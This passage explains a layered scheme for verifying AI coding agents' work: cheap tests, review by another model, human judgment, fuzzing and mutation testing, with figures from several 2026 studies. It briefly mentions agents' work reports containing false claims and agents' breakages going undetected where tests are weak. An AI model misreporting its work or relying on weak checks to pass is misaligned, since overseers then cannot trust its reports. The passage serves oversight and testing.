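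4. **Another model reviews the patch, the logs and the work report.** It can find design problems, untested cases and false claims. It comes after the tests because it costs more and its objections are less reliable.
5. **A person judges what remains.** They settle disputed findings, decide whether unrequested changes may stay, and read any code that handles logins, payments or other people's data.

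Passing a quick early check is weak evidence that code will pass the later ones. In AgentSWE, Wang and colleagues graded 113 runs of AI-built agents that had passed an automatic validity check. In 33 of those runs, the output still had a fault serious enough to cap its score.

Fuzzing, large load tests and formal proof take longer, so they are best suited to code where a failure would be especially serious. *SAFuzz* (2026) notes that formal verification needs manual work and minutes of computing per program, and that fuzzing needs well-designed code to feed inputs to the right parts of the program.

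Some projects already arrange their checks this way. *scicode-lint* (2026) describes a tool that looks for mistakes in scientific code. The tool's developer checked it in six layers, starting with 15 free checks that take seconds and ending with trials that use a frontier model and real scientific code. The expensive last layer was necessary because a detection rule could pass its own tests and still raise false alarms on real code.

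If the agent repairs anything along the way, the team has to rerun the earlier checks.

The team should also use mutation testing, which inserts bugs into the code to check whether the tests catch them. *SWE-Prometheus* (2026) graded the tests of 60 projects this way, then counted how often agents' changes appeared to break something. The rate was 13% where the tests caught the inserted bugs, 8% where they missed them, and 0% where the tests were weakest. The agents were probably no more careful in that last group, where the tests couldn't detect the damage.
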